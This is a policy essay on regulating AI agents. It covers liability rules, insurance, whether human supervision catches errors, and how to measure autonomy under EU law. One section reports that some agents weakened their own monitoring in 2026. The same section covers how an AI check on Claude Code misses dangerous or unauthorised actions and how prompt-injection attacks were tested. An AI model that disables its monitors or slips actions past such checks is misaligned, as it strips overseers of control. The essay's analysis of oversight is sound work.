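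| What the company does | Value of automating | Cost of supervision | Average loss from mistakes | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automates without supervision | 8 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Automates with token supervision | 8 | 1 | 9 | −2 |
| Automates with real supervision | 8 | 3 | 2 | +3 |
| Does not automate, because of a ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no rule and no liability, the company would skip supervision and keep the full 8. A supervision condition that everyone obeyed would turn society's loss of 2 per task into a gain of 3. But a company that gets away with token supervision still causes the loss of 2. If 30% of supervision is token, the average gain falls to 1.5 per task, and at 60% it reaches zero. The supervision condition therefore beats the ban as long as less than 60% of supervision is token.

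Companies have a motive to cheat because nominal supervision saves them 2 per task. If inspectors catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 per task to remove that motive. Shavell applies the same reasoning to damages, which should rise with the chance of escaping liability.

The comparison so far assumes that everyone obeys the ban. Companies that evaded it by hiring clerks to approve everything without reading it would cause the same loss of 2 as companies with token supervision. If 60% of companies did this under the ban, society would lose an average of 1.2 per task, while a supervision condition with the same rate of cheating would break even. A ban does better only if it is considerably harder to evade than the supervision condition.

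### Tasks that are not worth their risk

Fault-based liability also gives companies a reason to supervise, as long as courts can recognise token supervision as careless. A company that supervises properly pays 3 and owes nothing for the mistakes that remain, so it will automate any task worth more than 3. But those mistakes cost other people 2 on average, so society benefits only if the task is worth more than 5. Automating a task worth 4 therefore earns the company 1 but leaves society 1 worse off.

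A supervision condition has the same weakness if the company doesn't have to pay for the remaining harm. If more than three-quarters of automated tasks were worth 4 and the rest 8, a ban would do better even if all supervision were real. Strict liability solves this problem for companies that can pay, because they bear the full cost of 5 and leave the less valuable tasks to people. A legislator could also require supervision and make companies pay for the mistakes that supervisors miss.

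*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, describes an opposite approach that offers companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity might make companies more open about failures, which would help regulators. But in the example, an immune company with real supervision would still automate tasks worth between 3 and 5.

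Courts may not be willing to impose strict liability on AI companies. They usually reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Both Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and Aguirre compare developing the most advanced AI to such activities. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will agree under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He expects fault-based claims to push companies towards better testing and controls anyway, as they have in computer security.

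Agents are also becoming more common, which makes them a worse fit for the traditional test for strict liability, which requires an activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects that requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The example suggests one reason to agree, since small losses on tasks worth between 3 and 5 add up when thousands of companies automate them.

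### Firms that cannot pay

Strict liability works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. A company with assets of 100 that causes a loss of 1,000 pays 100 and goes bankrupt, and the victim bears the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The table shows what a company keeps, on average, from a task worth 8.

| Company's choice | Fault-based liability, ample assets | Strict liability, ample assets | Strict liability, assets of 100 |
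|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Token supervision | −2 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Real supervision | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |

The small company does best by not supervising its AI. It pays an average of only 1 for mistakes, so it would lose money by spending 3 to prevent most of them. It would even automate a task worth 2, at a net loss to society of 8.

Under strict liability, real supervision saves a company money only if its assets exceed 375. Supervision reduces the chance of a mistake by 0.8 percentage points, and 0.8% of 375 is 3, the cost of supervising. Under fault-based liability the threshold is 300, because a company that supervises properly escapes liability altogether. Shavell's 2005 survey shows more generally that fault-based liability works somewhat better when companies cannot pay in full. But neither rule gives a company with assets of only 100 a financial reason to supervise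 properly.

A fine for missing supervision can work on the same company because the fine doesn't have to match the harm. If inspectors caught one unsupervised task in twenty, a fine of 100 would cost the company an average of 5 per task, more than the 3 it saved by skipping supervision. Shavell makes a similar point about taxes. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for a $1 million accident, but if the accident has a 1% chance, the firm can pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. If a tax on agents fell as supervision improved, it would affect both how carefully firms use agents and how much they use them, provided the tax authority could tell real supervision from token supervision.

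Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive damages of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout is less sure about smaller startups.

A badly designed rule could also move work to companies with fewer assets at risk. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for a specialised field to a higher standard of care than general ones, but warns that rich developers might then stop building specialised agents and leave them to weaker companies, whose products could be less safe.

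### A catastrophe that supervision cannot prevent

Suppose every automated task also carries a tiny chance of catastrophe, which supervision does not reduce. Each task gains 3 under real supervision, so a ban is better once the average loss from catastrophe exceeds 3 per task. If a fifth of supervision is token, the average gain is only 2, and a ban is better once that loss exceeds 2.

A one-in-a-million chance of a €3 billion loss is exactly enough to cancel the gain of 3 (€3,000). But if companies automated a million such tasks a year, a loss that size would happen about once a year, which is hard to believe of ordinary office agents. For a loss of €3 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance per task is enough, and at the same million tasks a year the loss would happen about once in a thousand years. Nobody could rule out a risk that small by watching agents for a decade. The model therefore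 gives little support to banning the invoice agent, but it can support banning a system capable of causing a vast loss.

The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance were ten times smaller, the ban would give up a gain of 3 to avoid an average loss of 0.3. Liability cannot solve this problem by leaving the estimate to companies, because no company could pay €3 trillion. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, existing liability law does not adequately deter very large harms, though AI harms will probably be fairly traceable to particular systems and companies.

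### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make a small company act as if it had more to lose. Suppose the company with assets of 100 has to insure the full 1,000, and the insurer can see how well the company supervises its agent. The premium would be about 2 with real supervision and 10 with none. Real supervision would then cost the company 5, including the premium, and would become its best choice.

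If the insurer cannot distinguish real from token supervision, a fully insured company has no financial reason to supervise. The insurer would expect this and charge about 10. No company would pay that to automate a task worth 8, so insurance would have the same effect as a ban. A large company could avoid this by agreeing to pay the first 400 of any loss itself, which would make real supervision worthwhile. The small company could not credibly promise to do the same.

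Small companies are unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily, because they would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group on AI that insurance depends on liability. A company that owes nothing for harm to outsiders has no loss from that harm to insure.

There is good evidence from oil drilling that compulsory insurance can work. In 2001 Texas required drillers to buy insurance for damage they could not otherwise afford to pay for. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and that they produced less. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably while large drillers' did not, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary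 of the study. The small drillers with the worst records left the market, and most of their production moved to larger, cleaner firms.

The Texas insurers could base their premiums partly on each driller's safety record. But Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little history of AI losses to study, and that one badly adjusted AI system on a production line could lead to thousands of identical claims at once. Simultaneous claims are a serious problem for insurers, who normally rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time.

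Some insurers are responding by excluding AI. In January 2026 the American organisation that drafts standard policy wording introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Such an exclusion is a private version of an autonomy restriction, or an even broader one, because it applies equally to well-supervised and unsupervised agents. A company with this exclusion in its policy gets no discount for better supervision. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market split on AI cover, with no clear standard.

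Other insurance products come closer to making supervision a condition of cover. The startup Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that runs the monitor can see whether it works, which partly solves the problem of token supervision.

But insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout acknowledges that some have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to complete box-ticking exercises that protected them from liability. An AI insurer that did the same would reward token supervision. Trout says existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophes, and proposes requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. If there were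 only one insurer, developers could not shop around for a less demanding one. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research but could benefit from such a requirement.

### Developer or deployer

An AI agent has no assets, so the law has to choose which of the companies behind it should pay for its mistakes. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes. Shavell's two reasons for this are that employers often know more about preventing harm and usually have more money. Both reasons support making the deployer pay, because it decides what the agent may do and who supervises it. They can also support making the developer pay, especially when the deployer is a small company using an agent it cannot inspect or change.

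Economists usually recommend placing liability on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. With AI agents, several companies can each reduce part of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a company that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention, and that current law exposes the person who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, particularly for model developers.

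Splitting liability among firms can weaken each firm's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose a developer, a cloud host and a deployer each pay a third of every loss under strict liability. Real supervision would cost the deployer 3 but save it only about 2.7 on average, so it would stop supervising unless the other two paid it to continue. The deployer has to bear at least 37.5% of the loss to have a reason to supervise. Fault-based liability avoids this problem in principle, because a firm pays for the whole loss if it alone was careless. But a court then has to judge how careful each firm was.

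The deployer is also the developer's customer, and customers can sometimes demand safety without help from the law. Shavell's 1980 article uses restaurants to show when this fails. If diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell which ones are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Companies choosing between agents may likewise know the average risk but not which agents are safer.

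A developer could show that its agent is easy to oversee by promising to pay when the agent fails. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that this is the only way to certify real oversight, because nobody can tell from a system's output whether oversight is real. In the worked example, a company that promised 500 for every mistake would spend an average of 4 with real supervision, including the cost of supervising, and 5.5 with token supervision, so the promise would be cheaper for a company that meant it. Bauer, who works at a compliance firm, says it is unclear how large a promise courts would enforce. An inspector can test an off-switch, so a promise is not the only way to certify every kind of oversight, but the argument is more convincing when the question is whether a reviewer is paying attention.

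Companies may also try to pass responsibility to users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". If that defence had succeeded, Google would have had less reason to prevent errors that it could correct far more easily than millions of separate users could.

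More autonomy might reduce a developer's liability. Courts often apply strict liability to defective products but usually require only reasonable care from services. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, so fault-based liability may suit them better, with the company directing them bearing some responsibility. A developer could then gain from giving its agent more autonomy, unless the standard of reasonable care also rose.

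A sensible division of liability would make developers pay for design faults and deployers pay for failures of supervision, with the richer company covering the loss if the other cannot. In the invoice case, the developer would pay if the off-switch did not work, and the deployer would pay if nobody was there to press it. Courts will need good records to tell these failures apart. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when such evidence is truly unavailable, but adds that missing evidence is "not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could reasonably presume that the company responsible for the missing records was at fault, which would give companies a reason to keep records.

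## Does human supervision reduce harm?

A supervision requirement is worth enforcing only if supervisors catch a good share of the mistakes that matter. Catching four in five makes a company's agent much safer, but catching one in ten does little except give the company someone to blame. Researchers have measured catch rates close to both figures, and the rate seems to depend a lot on how organisations arrange the work.

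### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or overlook problems the machine failed to flag. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews medical experiments on both effects.

In one experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

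Both experiments included far more AI errors than a good system would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the effect in a clinic may be smaller. Experience helped but did not solve the problem, and training may not solve it either. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted serious errors in a language model's advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show how much the course had helped.

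People also defer to each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert. A company that requires two approvals may therefore not get two independent opinions if the second clerk can see that the first has approved.

Supervisors can lose the skill they need to spot errors. In a study in Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

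People who review one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall performance, and only someone with access to all the records could have supervised it properly.

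### Supervisors who take the blame

People often blame a supervisor who had little chance of preventing a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such supervisors to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the supervisor, however, protects the technology and harms the person nearest to it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began, and had told staff to cut corners when testing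 valves.

The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to override the automatic safety system, but their instruments misled them, and overriding it made the accident worse. A law that gives supervisors the power to intervene also needs to ensure that they have accurate information. Elish sees a similar mismatch between responsibility and control in the Uber crash in Tempe, after which the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

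A badly drafted supervision requirement could make the clerk who reviews an AI agent's invoice payments answerable for every approval. The company could then set an impossible pace and blame the clerk for the errors that got through. Penalties for poor supervision should therefore fall mainly on the company, which decides how many payments the clerk must check and what information the clerk can see.

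### Rules that assume oversight works

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised an official's discretion to overrule it, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can escape a rule against fully automated decisions by adding a person who signs whatever the machine produces. Officials have a more substantial role when they can overrule the machine, but Green found that they often use this discretion badly. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk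 score. None of the seven documents defined meaningful oversight precisely.

Green also argues that these policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for the system's errors.

Most of this evidence predates current AI agents, and Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm decides a particular case. The criticism therefore applies directly to a clerk approving payments, but much less to a spending limit or an automatic stop, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

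### Experiments that combine people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tests with different scoring. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

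The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and averaged 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.19, but there were too few of these results to rule out chance.

It mattered even more who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

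| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the AI wrongly overrule it.

These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.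 AI agents did most of the finding and reading of papers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some individual results may be wrong.

In their update, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review included only three experiments in which researchers assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. They caution that the new comparison does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

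In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This closely resembles a clerk approving an agent's payment. A law requiring such approval is therefore most useful while people are better at the task than the agent, and may do harm once the agent is better. Lobel sees this danger in rules requiring human involvement. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it could still be worth having if they reliably stopped the one payment that would ruin a supplier.

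### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can share a high-stakes task comes from a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

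| Measure | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Number of readings by radiologists | Standard | 44% lower |

The detection rates and the reduction in readings come from an earlier paper on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to test whether the AI procedure was substantially worse on this measure, and the results showed that it was not.

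The AI score directed radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Only 7% of scans received the highest score, but they contained 85% of the cancers the radiologists found. The radiologists found six cancers among some 30,000 women with scores from 1 to 7. If they had read every scan twice, most of the second readings would have been for women who almost certainly had no cancer.

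The researchers also planned for automation bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they searched the scan themselves before seeing the marks. Checking a mark took little effort because the radiologist only had to look at that part of the image.

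The radiologists were also well qualified. Only those with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone, and most of the 16 in the trial read at least 5,000 a year. They kept the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests. The researchers had also decided in advance that they could halt the trial if cancer detection fell to 3 per 1,000.

The trial is limited as evidence for supervision because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. It therefore cannot show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's work, only that AI improved theirs. It also used one AI product and one reading centre, and did not measure deaths. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on the AI. However, results from routine screening elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0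 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark with AI support, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

Even so, the Swedish result is evidence against measuring safety by the amount of human review. A law requiring two radiologists for every scan would have prohibited the procedure that found more cancers. Human review might be reduced even further. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study in which leaving low-risk scans to the AI cut human reading of standard digital mammograms by 62%. Detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000, but women were also called back at a higher rate.

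### How people supervise coding agents

An agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, and the person supervising it usually has other work to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions without any manual approval roughly doubled by the time people had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

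Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean the user caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help. The figures also do not measure how many errors users missed in the 91% of turns they did not interrupt.

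Supervision was less common on harder work. Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of actions taken toward complex goals. Anthropic says both figures are probably too high.

Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent processing invoices that mistook a forged invoice for a genuine one would have no reason to ask.

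Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and gains when people use them with fewer interruptions, so its advice needs evidence of how many dangerous actions people stop.

### Approval fatigue and AI supervisors

Anthropic published such evidence in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many users. In auto mode, a separate AI check examines each action before Claude Code takes it and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

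According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was studying. In each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

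The AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), and its performance did not fall over time. The testers caught only six that it missed, so asking for a person's approval as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%, if the testers had been equally attentive with the check running.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

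People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer questions that are more worth considering. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections surely reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in the plan, but the difference suggests that a clerk would do better to review an agent's rules for a payment run than to approve each of 400 payments.

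The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the AI check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about criminals hiding instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm tried 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

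Actions that look ordinary may be harder for an AI check to judge. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test, on an older Claude model, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This account is second-hand and covers a single test built around ambiguous situations, so it deserves less weight than the larger study. A command to delete a company's database is obviously dangerous, but recognising an unauthorised action requires knowing what the user wanted. An AI check on the invoice agent might similarly block a payment to a known fraudster but allow one that the finance director had meant to dispute.

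An AI supervisor can also share the agent's weaknesses. Palmer recommends using a genuinely different model as the reviewer, so that a system does not review its own work. The agent must be unable to switch off its supervisor, since some agents weakened their own monitoring in 2026.

### A ban, better supervision or an outcome rule

Many of these failures occurred when a person had to approve or decide cases one after another. Autonomy restrictions usually require that arrangement, so the evidence counts against such restrictions at least as much as against a supervision condition. For example, if a legislator forbids agents to pay invoices without approval because clerks are poor supervisors, clerks will still have to approve the invoices.

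A complete ban on a system avoids this problem because nobody has to supervise it. Green recommends that governments reject algorithms that violate fundamental rights or cannot be trusted, even if an official would make the final decision. The same reasoning supports banning an agent whose errors would be irreversible and whose supervisors have little chance of catching them. But banning systems that people can supervise well would lose their benefits. In the Swedish trial, screening without AI found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women.

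For the invoice agent, the evidence favours giving the clerk a few payments chosen for their risk, enough time to examine them, and the power to hold a transfer. Remote staff for driverless cars similarly help only when needed. The clerk also needs information that the agent lacks. A clerk who reads only the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake, but can discover the fraud by phoning the supplier on a known number. Automatic limits and an independent AI check can cover the remaining payments, while someone with access to all the records looks for patterns across payments.

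An outcome rule would let a company replace ineffective approvals with whatever works better. A law that required only a person's approval would have favoured the method that stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands over the one that stopped 89%. But measuring results can take a long time when harm is rare. The Swedish researchers followed about 106,000 women for two years, and their result is still compatible with anything from 35% fewer cancers between screenings to 18% more. Few companies could produce evidence on that scale before their agents had done serious damage.

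A company can measure its supervision much faster by planting known errors and counting how many its supervisors catch. The law could then require a catch rate suited to the possible harm and let the company decide how to use people and software to achieve it. Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify in writing why it should be used, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. A similar duty on companies, with approval from a regulator instead of the public, would allow a well-supervised invoice agent to act alone. It would also bar an agent whose errors could kill someone if the company could not show that anyone would catch them.

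## Can regulators measure autonomy and detect token supervision?

A regulator has to identify the systems that act alone to enforce an autonomy restriction, and find out whether supervision is real to enforce a supervision condition. These tasks overlap more than they seem to, because a system is effectively acting alone if its supervisor approves everything without reading it.

### One agent on three scales

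Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that puts every invoice through the same fixed steps and uses a language model only to read the document could meet the first definition but not the second. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which systems can be more or less agent-like, along with interaction with the environment, learning, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time.

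Scales of autonomy also differ. Earlier sections described two, one based on the user's role and the other on what the AI model decides. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by a European think tank, proposes a third, which combines the breadth of an agent's tasks, who controls when and how it acts, and its access to outside systems.

Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, is a useful test case. It navigated websites on its own but handed control back to the user to enter passwords and asked for confirmation before placing an order.

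| Scale | What it measures | Operator's level |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 2 of 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model decides | Probably 4 of 5, because the model chose the steps |
| Interface | Tasks, control and access together | Arguably 4 of 5, because it used the open web but needed sign-off for purchases |

Only the first rating comes from the scale's creators. Interface describes Operator as an early agent with limited autonomy and doesn't assign it a level, but the checks it describes for level 4 agents include approving plans and signing off on transactions. None of the three scales is wrong, since each measures something different, but a law that burdened "level 4 agents" would cover Operator under two of them and exempt it under the other.

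### Basing liability on the level of autonomy

Interface wants legal categories to follow levels of autonomy. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind the technology once the car drives itself. Users would generally be liable at levels 1 to 3, because they are still in charge of the agent, and responsibility would shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5. Strict liability might suit level 5 agents, which have very open-ended access and leave few opportunities for oversight. It might also suit level 4 agents if their built-in checks did not reduce the risk enough.

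Operator's level would therefore affect who paid for a mistaken purchase. At level 2 the user would normally pay, and at level 4 OpenAI would bear more of the cost. Interface is not entirely consistent about the boundary either, since in its summary responsibility starts to move at level 3.

The principle that liability should follow control is sound, and Interface hopes it would encourage developers to build approval steps, monitoring dashboards and emergency overrides. But an autonomy level is a crude measure of control. A developer could lower its product's level by adding approval requests that users click through, which would shift liability to users without giving them any more real control. Interface also worries that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability. It wants neither developers nor users to escape liability completely, and it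 accepts that nobody yet has a good way to assign the levels in practice.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest how an outside body could assign autonomy levels. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never exceeds a stated level of autonomy. A government institute, non-profit or private company would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that level. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer that gave the invoice agent a new tool for editing the supplier database would have to apply again, although minor updates could get a quicker review.

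In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise the tester adds help in stages, starting with approvals and refusals, then advice, and so on, until the agent succeeds. The level reflects the least help it needed. Feng and colleagues prefer this to inspecting the agent's code, which takes fewer resources but does not show how the agent deals with a user.

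However, the test partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an invoice agent pays everything without asking and gets one invoice in ten wrong, but the test requires a 95% success rate. The agent fails the first round, so the tester starts looking for a lower autonomy level, even though nobody approves anything it does in normal use. A simpler check would be to leave the agent's requests unanswered and see whether it waits or carries on.

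A harder problem is that users can often change the level of autonomy themselves. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, is a single setting that removes the need to approve each action. The same product can therefore be more autonomous one day than the next.

A certifier could rate each agent at the highest level of autonomy that any of its settings allows. Most general-purpose agents would then probably be level 4 or 5, and people could learn little from the certificate about how a particular company used them. The developer could instead lock the setting, which would work for an agent that runs on the developer's servers but not for one whose code customers can edit. The most practical answer may be to regulate how the company uses the agent and require it to log which setting applied to each action, though the log would not show whether a clerk had read what they approved.

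### The word "solely" in EU law

Courts and regulators have already faced this problem in the law on automated decisions about people. That law would rarely apply to the invoice agent, but it shows what happens when a legal duty depends on whether a machine decided alone.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

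This is an autonomy restriction. Read literally, the word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green described, because adding a person to sign off the machine's answers would avoid the restriction.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), took a broader view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

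The judges were concerned about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know the method. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a breach can occur even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied.

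The ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision by dividing it between two companies. It also gives regulators something to measure, namely how often the final decision follows the score. But the judges did not say how often is too often, or examine what a loan officer would have to do to make the decision a human one. Even a careful officer might agree with nearly every low score if the scores were accurate.

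### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

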